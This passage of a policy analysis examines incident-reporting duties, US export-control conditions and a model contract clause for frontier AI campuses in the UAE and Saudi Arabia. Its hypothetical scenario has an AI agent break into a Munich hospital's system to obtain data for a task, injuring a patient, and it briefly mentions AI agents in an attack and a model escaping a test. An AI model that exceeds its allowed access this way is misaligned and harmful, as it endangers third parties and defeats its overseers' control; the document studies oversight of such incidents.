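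| EU code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Same | 5 days | Same |
| EU code, death | Same | 10 days | Same |
| EU code, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Same | 15 days | Same |

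California's SB 53, as published on the legal website CounselStack, requires an initial report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer can amend the report later. The EU code calls for more follow-up, with an update at least every four weeks while an incident continues and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

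California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and officials must weigh trade secrets and security before passing them on. They may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The list doesn't include foreign governments, so if the American tenant reported a failure on the example campus to California, the host government might never hear about it. EU officials must also protect trade secrets in the reports they receive.

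California will publish a yearly summary of incident reports from January 2027, with the incidents combined and the names removed. The summary may show how often models fail, but a host government won't be able to tell from it whether its own campus has a problem.

A high reporting threshold can matter more than any deadline. At a hearing in August, an official from California's emergency office told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop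 new AI safety plans*).

The same problem affects stolen weights. If someone copied the American tenant's model from the example campus and nobody had yet been harmed, the EU code would require the tenant to report the theft within five days, but California and New York would not yet require a report.

### One break-in, hour by hour

Suppose it is March 2027, when New York's law is in force. The American tenant sells its latest model in the United States and Europe, and its engineers also use it as an agent on the example campus. At hour 0, the agent is looking for medical data to complete a task and breaks into a Munich hospital's appointment system.

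At hour 6, the operator's monitoring software flags thousands of connections to a German address that the tenant has never contacted. The operator can see the volume of traffic but not its content. The traffic could come from a legitimate download, an intruder using the tenant's account, or the tenant's own agent. An administrator opens a support ticket.

At hour 9, the hospital notices strange log-ins and shuts the system down. Staff lose track of an urgent appointment, and a patient is injured as a result. The injury probably makes the break-in reportable in California and New York.

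The developer's security team reads the ticket at hour 14 and pauses the agent. Its engineers then spend more than a day going through the logs, and at hour 48 they confirm that the agent broke into the hospital. They also learn about the injury.

If every clock starts at hour 48, California's 24-hour limit ends first, at hour 72. It applies only if patients are still in imminent danger, for example because the agent altered their records, and the report would probably go to a German authority. The EU code's two-day limit, which applies if the hospital counts as critical infrastructure and the damage is irreversible, ends at hour 96. New York's 72-hour limit ends at hour 120, and the EU code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach ends at hour 168, or day 7. California's ordinary 15-day limit and the EU code's limit for serious harm to health both end on day 17.

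Lawyers could dispute when the clock starts in New York. If the operator's ticket gave the developer enough facts at hour 14 to reasonably believe that a critical incident had happened, the deadline would move up 34 hours, to hour 86. The developer could answer that odd traffic proves very little and that nobody had told it about the patient. Both arguments are plausible, so a cautious developer would report by hour 86 and correct the details later.

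All these dates depend heavily on the operator's ticket. Without it, the developer might have found the break-in during a weekly log review on day 7. New York's deadline would then have been day 10, and California's day 22. If the developer had taken 72 days to notice, as Anthropic did with the police tip, California's deadline would have been day 87.

The operator's monitoring will help only with incidents that produce unusual traffic. An attack with thousands of connections stands out, but a single form sent to a police website looks like ordinary browsing.

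### The same break-in with other duty-bearers

If only the operator had to report, a 72-hour limit that started with the first suspicion would end at hour 78. A government would hear about the break-in 42 hours before New York's deadline for the developer, but the report would contain only the customer's name, the German address and the amount of traffic. The operator couldn't tell whether an AI model was responsible, and the developer would have no legal duty to explain. The limit might never start if it depended on the operator knowing the cause.

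Now suppose only the host government has a duty to report incidents to other countries. Its law requires companies on the campus to report to the national cybersecurity agency within 72 hours of confirming an incident, and its officials take two more days to check each report and send it abroad. Germany and the United States would then receive the report at hour 168. Until then, the hospital would know that someone had broken in but not that the intruder was an AI agent, and it would lack the logs showing which records the agent changed.

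The host government would probably report this incident fairly honestly. The model and the operator are both American, so an accurate report would not embarrass the government or local companies.

That changes if the agent belongs to the host-state tenant. The foreign developer laws may not cover the tenant, as explained earlier, and under local law the tenant would report to a government that owns it. The hospital's technicians could trace the attack to an internet address held by the American operator and send the operator a complaint. By perhaps hour 24, the operator would have the complaint and its own traffic records, which together point clearly to the tenant.

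Without a reporting duty, the operator could forward the complaint to the tenant and close the ticket. The duty would require it to tell Washington by hour 78, and American officials could then warn Germany. The operator also holds this tenant's encryption keys, so it could read the agent's stored logs and find the cause itself. It shouldn't do so without a clear legal right, because the logs may contain government data, but it can preserve a copy so that nobody deletes the evidence before the legal question is settled.

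### Reporting through the host or directly

The Gulf states have already dealt with a similar question about bank accounts. In 2010, Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to identify their American customers and report the accounts to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Banks that refuse can lose 30 percent of certain payments from the United States. Many banks couldn't comply without breaking secrecy or privacy laws at home, so the US Treasury negotiated agreements with their governments.

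There are two types of agreement. Under Model 1, banks report to their own government, which sends the information to the IRS. Under Model 2, banks report directly to the IRS with their government's permission. The UAE signed a Model 1 agreement in 2015, and Saudi Arabia signed one in 2016. Switzerland and Japan were among the few countries that chose Model 2.

The direct route is faster. A Model 2 bank normally has to report by the end of March on accounts it held the previous year, while a Model 1 government has until the end of September to send its banks' data. The extra six months do little harm to a tax investigation, but even two extra days could be harmful in an AI incident, since an agent might still have access to a hospital's systems or a thief might still be copying files.

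The effect on candor is harder to judge. A host government can remove awkward details from a report or quietly discourage companies from filing one. FATCA leaves some room for this too. If a Model 1 bank seriously breaks the rules, the IRS must notify the bank's government first and can treat the bank as noncompliant only if the problem continues for 18 months. But an engineer in Abu Dhabi may write more frankly to a local agency, when the law requires the report, than to a foreign agency whose right to ask is in doubt.

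Model 2 also relied partly on the host government. If an existing customer refused to let a Swiss bank share information, the bank reported only the number and total value of such accounts, and the IRS then had to ask the Swiss government for the names. The details of the customers with the most to hide therefore still went through the host. A direct-reporting agreement for a campus could fail in the same way if it depended on each tenant's consent, because the host-state tenant might refuse.

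FATCA also shows what a host might want in return for more reporting. In 2024 Switzerland signed a new agreement to move to Model 1, partly because the United States will then send it information about Swiss customers of American banks. A Gulf government might accept more reporting to Washington if Washington promised to warn it about failures of the same models in American data centers. If a model breaks out of a test in Texas, the operators of every other site running it would benefit from knowing.

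The precedent is encouraging because it shows that both Gulf governments will collect information from their own companies for the United States under a standing agreement. But that information was mostly about American taxpayers, whom the hosts had little reason to protect, whereas incident reports could concern a company that belongs to the ruling family. Incident reports also can't wait until September.

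For a campus, it would be better to send the same report to both governments at the same time. The host would get it no later than Washington, which answers part of the sovereignty objection, and couldn't delay or edit the American copy. The UAE and Saudi Arabia may resist, since both chose to pass on bank data themselves. A reasonable compromise would be to let the host add comments within a few days but not hold the report back.

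### Secrecy law and the temptation to stay silent

A company can't report an incident candidly if doing so is a crime. A 2011 Saudi law punishes the disclosure of classified information with up to 20 years in prison, and the government decides what to classify. In the UAE, a 2021 law against online rumors and cybercrime sets a minimum of two years in prison for spreading false news during a crisis. A confidential notice to a regulator probably doesn't count as spreading news. But early incident reports often contain mistakes, and during a missile attack, an administrator in Abu Dhabi might prefer to wait for the official version.

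Swiss criminal law forbids people to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil, so Switzerland's original FATCA agreement gave banks permission in advance to report to the IRS. A campus agreement could give the same advance permission for a fixed list of facts: the time and type of incident, the companies involved, the model's digital fingerprint, and whether its weights are secure. The host could still keep all other information secret, such as the position of air defenses or what ministries ask their chatbots.

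Some companies will not want to report an incident even if the law allows it. An operator may not want to report its biggest customer. A developer may fear for its sales or share price, and a host may worry that news of a theft will drive away other tenants. Penalties can counter this reluctance, but the form of the report also matters. A company will be more willing to send a first notice if it is short, confidential and not an admission of fault.

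Reports from outsiders can also make it riskier to stay silent about an incident. California accepts reports from members of the public through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A repair technician at the example campus could use it from a phone. But the state is required to review only the reports that developers file, so it may ignore the technician's, and its whistleblower law doesn't cover the landlord's employees. A campus agreement should therefore protect anyone who reports to either government.

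Reporting is most awkward when the host government itself misuses the model. If a ministry uses the host-state tenant's model to break into a neighboring country's power company, a report to both governments would warn the suspect of the investigation. The operator could reduce the damage by copying its traffic records to the United States every day, so that copies are already there before anyone suspects misuse. The records show which tenant connected to which address and when, but not what anyone wrote. The host might still object, with some justification, because even these records reveal something about its foreign operations.

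### Who should send which report

The first notice and the full report need different authors. European cybersecurity law already separates the two reports. Important organizations such as hospitals and cloud providers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The table applies a similar division to the example campus, with the 24 hours starting when a company suspects an incident and the 72 hours when a company confirms one.

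| Incident | First notice, within 24 hours | Full report, within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful model behavior | Tenant that runs the model, or the operator if it can't explain suspicious traffic | Tenant that runs the model |
| Theft of model files over the network | Operator | Tenant whose files they are |
| Theft of a drive | Operator, after the landlord alerts it | Operator on the theft, tenant on the contents |
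| Misuse by a tenant's customer | Tenant that offers the service | Same tenant |
| Misuse by a tenant | Operator | Operator |
| Physical damage to the site | Operator | Operator on the site, each tenant on its model files |

The landlord is not assigned any reports of its own because it would be hard to bind under American law. Its contract should require it to alert the operator within an hour of a fire, a break-in or a missing drive, and the host government should put the same duty into law. On the campus across the road, the host-state company would have to send all these reports itself, under the host country's law.

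In the Munich case, the operator's notice would be due at hour 30 and the developer's full report at hour 120. The operator should first call the tenant, because many alarms have innocent explanations. If the tenant can show within the 24 hours that it was downloading a public dataset, the operator should record the answer and send no notice. If operators reported these alarms too, officials could receive so many false alarms that they stop reading them. One unexplained alarm a week at each of 20 campuses would already produce more than 1,000 notices a year.

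Real incidents will produce duplicate reports. For the Munich break-in, the operator would notify two governments. The developer would report to the same two governments and to California, New York and the EU, and the hospital would tell the German authorities. A shared incident number would stop officials from counting these eight reports as eight incidents. California could also remove one of the developer's reports, because SB 53 allows it to accept an equivalent federal report if a suitable federal rule ever exists.

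Officials shouldn't try to eliminate all the overlap, however, because it helps them detect delay. If the operator's notice records that it warned the developer at hour 14, the developer can't credibly claim that it first heard of the problem on day 10.

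## Choosing the legal instrument and the penalty

Nobody on a foreign campus has to follow this division of tests and reports until a law, export rule, contract or agreement between governments requires it. In the UAE, the obvious starting point is the US rule of July 10, 2026, because it determines who can receive advanced chips there.

### What the July 2026 rule left Washington

The text in the Federal Register creates a list of entities that may receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a license. The list covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, as well as G42, Core42, and the eight American companies named earlier. State-owned corporations and government contractors don't count as agencies, so a data center company owned by an Emirati sovereign wealth fund would still need a license unless it were listed separately.

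The rule does not limit the number of chips or require model testing or incident reporting. The government expects exporters to file about 50 fewer license applications a year across all the goods the rule covers. That reduces paperwork only slightly, and officials lose the chance to ask for something in return when they review each application.

Pietsch (2025) reports that when the Commerce Department approved Nvidia chip sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025, it required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Leber and colleagues point out that G42 can now buy chips without the earlier security conditions.

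The Commerce Department can still take a company off the list, and could do so as quickly as it added the company, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts rules like this one from the usual public notice and comment. It could also attach a condition to an entry. Entries already differ in what they allow. Baker McKenzie notes that G42 and Core42 can't use the wider exemption for sensitive goods that the American companies received.

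Such conditions have precedents. The 2024 program for approved data centers required high standards of physical security and cybersecurity, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China calls for customer checks, safeguards on remote access, and testing of the chips by a third party in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie. A condition about testing models would be new, but the department has made approvals depend on tests before.

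Companies must apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and considers American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's compliance record. If Anthropic, which isn't on the list, wanted to bring its own chips to Abu Dhabi, the department could require model tests as a condition of approval. But it would be odd to require them only of newcomers and not of OpenAI and xAI.

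Approved entities must also obey controls based on what the chips are used for. The law firm Covington describes a 2025 policy under which a company may need a license to supply advanced chips if it knows the chips will train a model for a Chinese company and the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The policy also covers Americans who provide services for such training. It would not cover a Gulf company that trains an untested model for its own country's ministries.

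Leber and colleagues warned in July that dropping the license conditions had also removed limits on Chinese customers' remote use of UAE data centers. Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closed that gap. Since November 19, advanced chips have required a license in any data center that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

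Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million in "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 340 of the B200 chips assumed earlier would reach it. A cluster that small would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the bureau is willing to make data centers check on customers operating far below the frontier.

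The November rule also applies if the Chinese customer arrives after the chips do. In that case, the owner or operator must get a license even if it took no part in the original sale. A safety duty could likewise apply to whoever owns or operates the chips.

But the November rule may have weakened the July list. Covington explains that, for the most advanced chips, the July rule relied on a worldwide license requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule. The November rule rescinds that requirement, and its summary doesn't mention the UAE. Anyone who wants to attach a safety condition to the list should first check whether the amended regulations still require a license from companies that aren't on it. If those companies don't need a license, removal from the list would have little effect on a company.

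### Whether a tenant is an end user

The July exemption applies only if "the ultimate consignee and all end users" are on the list. The ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives the goods. If the example campus were in the UAE, that party would be the host-state company that owns the chips. Export regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods.

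A tenant uses the chips in the everyday sense, but it doesn't receive them. It sends them work over a network while they stay in the landlord's building. Since 2009, the Commerce Department has taken the view that providing computing capacity to a customer is not in itself an export. On this reading, a tenant that only rents capacity isn't an end user.

The November rule supports this reading, because the bureau would have had less need for a separate control on remote customers if they already counted as end users. But Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also contains contestable claims about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese customers remotely, so the government may not accept this narrow view of its existing powers.

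If tenants aren't end users, the list covers a developer only when the developer imports chips itself. OpenAI's own entry could include a testing condition, but the host-state tenant on the example campus could train a frontier model without approval from any American official.

If tenants are end users, each must be on the list, or the chips need a license. An Anthropic training run on Oracle's cluster in Abu Dhabi would immediately raise the question of whether tenants are end users. G42's sister companies would also need approval, because G42's entry names only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology. The American companies' entries cover all their subsidiaries.

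A tenant that has 25,000 chips to itself, installs its own software and sends its own engineers into the data center looks more like an owner, and therefore a recipient, than one that submits jobs through a cloud account.

The bureau could settle the matter with one sentence of guidance, for example that anyone who rents at least 15,000 advanced chips is an end user. This would be the quickest way to bring the host-state tenant within the bureau's reach. The guidance would mainly affect future shipments, but a campus that keeps expanding or replacing its chips would soon need new ones. Anyone who favors this reading can propose it in comments on the November rule, which the bureau is accepting until January 19, 2027.

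### If G42 becomes an American company

The approval of G42 and Core42 runs out on April 6, 2027. According to the rule's introduction, the two companies will have to apply to keep their status if they have not become US companies by then. But the note in the regulation itself ends the approval on that date unless the bureau issues a notice, even if they have become US companies, so a careful lawyer would ask for the notice either way. If the bureau uses all 30 days to decide and another five to reply, G42 should apply by March 2.

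Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule never defines "become US companies". According to Leber and colleagues, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 could also create a new entity in the United States, according to MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Considers US Ownership Structure to Secure Advanced AI Chip Access*. No completed deal had emerged by early December.

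If G42 moved its headquarters and legal home to the United States, Congress could bind it directly. A duty on US cloud operators would then cover the clusters that G42 runs itself, including a campus like the host-state company's across the road. American courts could also collect fines from it more easily.

If American investors bought 51 percent of G42 and it remained an Emirati company, American law would be easier to enforce against the investors than against G42. A shareholder agreement might also leave important decisions with the old owners. Having a new American company buy the chips could change even less if the same managers in Abu Dhabi continued to run them. A safety duty should therefore apply to whichever company controls the cluster, wherever it is incorporated.

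Conversion could also let more companies receive chips without a license. If the bureau moved G42 to the list of American companies, G42's approval would presumably cover all its subsidiaries, as Microsoft's does.

April 2027 is still the best opportunity to add a safety condition, because G42 needs a decision from Washington and has accepted demanding conditions before. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 G42 built monitoring into its data centers to American specifications. This monitoring is designed to find diverted chips and won't test a model, but it may already collect some of the records an operator needs to report a large training run.

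### Saudi Arabia still needs licenses

The July rule doesn't cover Saudi Arabia, so officials can still attach conditions to each license for Humain. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Humain's first order and its October 2026 plan total about 45,000. Unless the department has approved more since, about 10,000 will need a new license, which could require model tests and incident reports.

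A testing duty is therefore easier to impose in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE, even though the Emirati organizations have trained more large models. Saudi Arabia would have reason to complain about the difference. The chance to impose the duty there may also not last, since Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if the United States gives other Gulf states similar treatment.

### Comparing the instruments

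The table compares four ways to make the duties binding.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can punish a breach | Time needed | How a later administration could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | American companies, and foreign companies with enough ties to the US | Regulators and courts | Probably a year or more | Only through Congress, though it could enforce the law weakly |
| Condition on the approved list | Companies on the list | Commerce Department | Weeks, if agencies agree | By amending the list without public notice |
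| Contract | Companies that sign | The other parties, in court or arbitration | Weeks or months | It couldn't, but the companies could change the terms |
| Agreement between governments | The two governments | The other government, mostly by withholding cooperation | Months or years | By withdrawing |

A federal statute would last longest, but Congress would first have to pass one, and the FRONTIER Act has not advanced since July. A statute would also be hard to apply to a landlord with no business in the United States.

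A condition on the list is much faster in principle, but the UAE waited 14 months between the announcement of its campus and the July rule, partly because American officials disagreed with one another. The Commerce Department also doesn't always control its own rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release.

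The list is also politically vulnerable. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* links at least ten policy decisions that benefited the UAE to a half-billion-dollar Emirati-backed investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. A future administration that accepted this account might cancel G42's approval, which would also end the safety condition. But G42 would then need licenses again, and officials could put the same condition in those.

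A contract can bind companies that no American statute or list covers, including the landlord and the host-state tenant. The agreement between Microsoft and G42 shows that such companies will accept operator duties by contract. But the parties may prefer to ignore a breach that embarrasses them both. English law, which many international contracts use, lets a contract give a third party the right to enforce a term. The campus contracts could give both governments this right and require their consent to any change in the safety terms.

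The contract and the list would work best together. To be on the list, a company would need to include the safety terms in its chip purchases, leases and service contracts. Washington could then punish a breach without waiting for Congress, and the contracts would bind tenants that aren't on the list. If a later president dropped the condition, the contracts would remain in force until they expired.

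An agreement between governments is still necessary for the few things only the host can grant, such as visas for auditors and permission to send incident reports abroad. The 2009 nuclear agreement shows that the UAE is willing to make such promises. Negotiators could start with those two points and leave the rest to contracts.

### What a breach would cost

The existing maximum penalties differ enormously. In the table, the developer has a yearly turnover of $50 billion, and the chips on the example campus cost $4 billion.

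| Law | Maximum fine | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million to $3 million |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion |
| US export controls, civil fine | Twice the value of the transaction, or about $375,000 if that is higher | $8 billion |

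At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the American tenant would pay about $225,000 an hour for its 75,000 chips, so California's maximum fine equals about four and a half hours of rent. A company that could release a profitable model a week earlier by skipping a test would hardly notice the fine, though bad publicity from a lawsuit might worry it more.

The export fine is large enough to change a company's plans, but it applies only to violations of export rules. Under the July rule, a company that skips a safety test breaks no export rule and pays nothing. It could face the $8 billion fine only if Washington made the test a condition of receiving the chips.

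Even then, $8 billion is an upper limit, because chips usually arrive in batches. If the $4 billion of chips came in 40 equal shipments and the violation concerned only one, the maximum would be $200 million. A company that received all its chips lawfully and skipped a test a year later could also argue that no shipment was unlawful. The condition should therefore specify which shipments a later breach affects.

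Serious export violations can also lead to criminal charges, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. The threat of prison probably deters the American operator more than any fine would, because its executives live in the United States. A manager of the host-state company who never travels to the country has much less to fear.

### Whether Washington would really cut off the chips

A ban on new chips works slowly and hurts the American developer that rents from the campus. If the owner of the example campus normally replaces a quarter of its chips each year, 25,000 would be overdue for replacement after the first year. If the tenants shared the loss in proportion to what they rent, the American developer would bear three quarters of it.

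The threat is weaker still if an American company owns the cluster. The company would have spent $4 billion on chips and would ask Washington to protect its investment. Gulf officials know this, so they may reasonably doubt that Washington would let an American cluster decay because an Emirati company skipped a biology test.

Washington can avoid part of the problem by punishing only the company at fault. In October 2025, it approved chips for American companies in the UAE while G42 was still waiting for further licenses, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, so it is willing to treat companies in the same country differently. The list makes this easy to repeat, because removing G42 from it would leave Oracle's approval intact.

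This works less well where the American company relies on the local one for its chips. At Stargate UAE, G42 probably owns the chips that OpenAI will use, so removing G42 from the list could also stop OpenAI's expansion. OpenAI or Oracle could protect itself by importing later chips under its own name. They should secure that right by contract before any dispute, while the landlord still has a reason to agree.

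The US government does sometimes cut off data center companies. In November 2026 it restricted technology shipments to Megaspeed, despite its links to Nvidia, and to six other Southeast Asian firms over suspected diversion of chips to China, according to International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026). Stopping such diversion has been a US priority for years, yet lawmakers still asked why the government had taken so long to act. Officials would find it much harder to win the case for restricting a company over a missed safety test in a friendly country.

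A complete ban is therefore credible mainly before the chips arrive, or after something as serious as the theft of frontier weights. For ordinary breaches, pausing the offending tenant's training until it complies would be better. If the host-state tenant refused to submit a test report, it would lose the use of 25,000 chips, which rent for about $1.8 million a day, while the American tenant kept working. The pause should be automatic, like the trading ban that Chinese companies faced.

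### A model clause

The following clause could go into every chip purchase, lease and service contract on the example campus. "Both governments" means the governments of the host state and the United States.

> A large tenant is one that rents enough chips to perform 10^26 training operations in 90 days. It must declare each planned training run to the operator, and the operator must notify both governments before the run starts. A large tenant must test every model it trains for dangerous abilities before its staff use the model, and again before release. Any company that offers the model to users must test its safeguards. The operator must obtain a security audit of the whole site every year, and the owner must let the auditor in. The operator must send both governments a first notice within 24 hours of suspecting a serious incident, and the tenant must send them a full report within 72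 hours of confirming one. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model are serious even if nobody suffers harm. If a tenant misses a test or a report, the operator must pause the tenant's training until it complies. If the site has no separate operator, the owner of the chips takes on the operator's duties. Companies under common control count as one company, and their sites count as one site. Nobody may transfer the chips, the site, its operation, or control of a company that has signed this clause until the new party accepts the same duties. Until then, the old party remains responsible.

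A longer annex could list the exceptions, such as which incidents the operator must report in full. Paragraph 5 makes the operator the fallback for the tenant, and the chip owner the fallback for the operator.

Paragraph 2 depends on how many chips the tenant rents, so it also covers models the tenant retrains. The host-state tenant would therefore have to test the open American model after retraining it for two weeks.

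### How companies might evade the clause

The host-state tenant could divide its 25,000 chips between two sister companies. Each would need 105 days to perform 10^26 operations, so neither would be a large tenant by itself. Paragraph 6 prevents this by counting the two companies together. For remote computing, the November rule similarly adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share work and data. Defining common control will be the difficult part in the Gulf, because one official may chair several companies without owning them. The contract could presume control wherever the same person or family can appoint most of the board.

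A single tenant could also rent 14,000 chips and finish a run of 10^26 operations in 94 days without ever counting as a large tenant. To cover this case, the clause needs a second trigger, such as a rule that any tenant counts as large once it has used 5 × 10^25 operations on one model. The operator would then learn of the run around day 47, later than it should but with half the run remaining.

The landlord might dismiss the American operator on day 27 of the host-state tenant's run and take over the cluster itself. Paragraph 5 would then require it to pause its own sister company's run if the tests were late, which it probably wouldn't do. The breach would at least be obvious to both governments, because they would already have a notice of the run and would know that the operator had left. But only Washington could do much about it, by removing the landlord from the list, so the clause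 is weak here if Washington isn't willing to do that.

Moving the half-trained model doesn't end the tenant's duty, because paragraph 2 covers every model the tenant trains. If the host-state company owns the campus across the road, the two campuses also count as one site under paragraph 6. A campus that belongs to an unrelated company and uses Chinese chips would be outside both the contracts and the American list, so only the host's law could impose operator duties there.

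Changes of ownership are easier to handle. If the landlord sold its chips to another Emirati company, the sale could require a license under the July rule unless the buyer was on the list. But an investor could buy the landlord's shares without moving any chips, and the export rule might not apply. Paragraph 7 covers this case because it applies to control of the company as well as ownership of the chips. The buyer would have to accept the clause before completing the purchase.

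No contract can override the host's secrecy laws, so the agreement between governments has to grant the advance permission for incident reports. The contracts should let the operator suspend frontier training if the host withdraws that permission.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security covers some of the same duties. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on November 9, 2026. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

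The Paris Call can't make this clause binding, because it leaves out the government that controls the chips and doesn't name a duty-bearer. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, and they could act on their promise by putting the clause in their leases and service contracts abroad, without waiting for any government. A landlord that wanted one of them as a tenant would then have to consider the clause.

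British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact on November 30. The Prime Minister's Office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Britain plans to pursue it through its G20 presidency in 2027. Saudi Arabia belongs to the G20, but the UAE doesn't, so Britain would have to invite the UAE separately.

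The compact's planned subjects fit the clause quite well. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding, so the members are unlikely to agree on who must report a missing drive within 24 hours. They might agree on the shorter principle that every site able to train a frontier model should have one named company responsible for testing and another responsible for giving first notice of an incident. Governments and companies could then write the details into their own agreements.

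There is no clear public record of Saudi Arabia or the UAE joining the Paris Call or responding to the British proposal. Before the G20 negotiations begin, Britain could ask both governments which company on each of their largest campuses would report a theft of model weights, and to whom.
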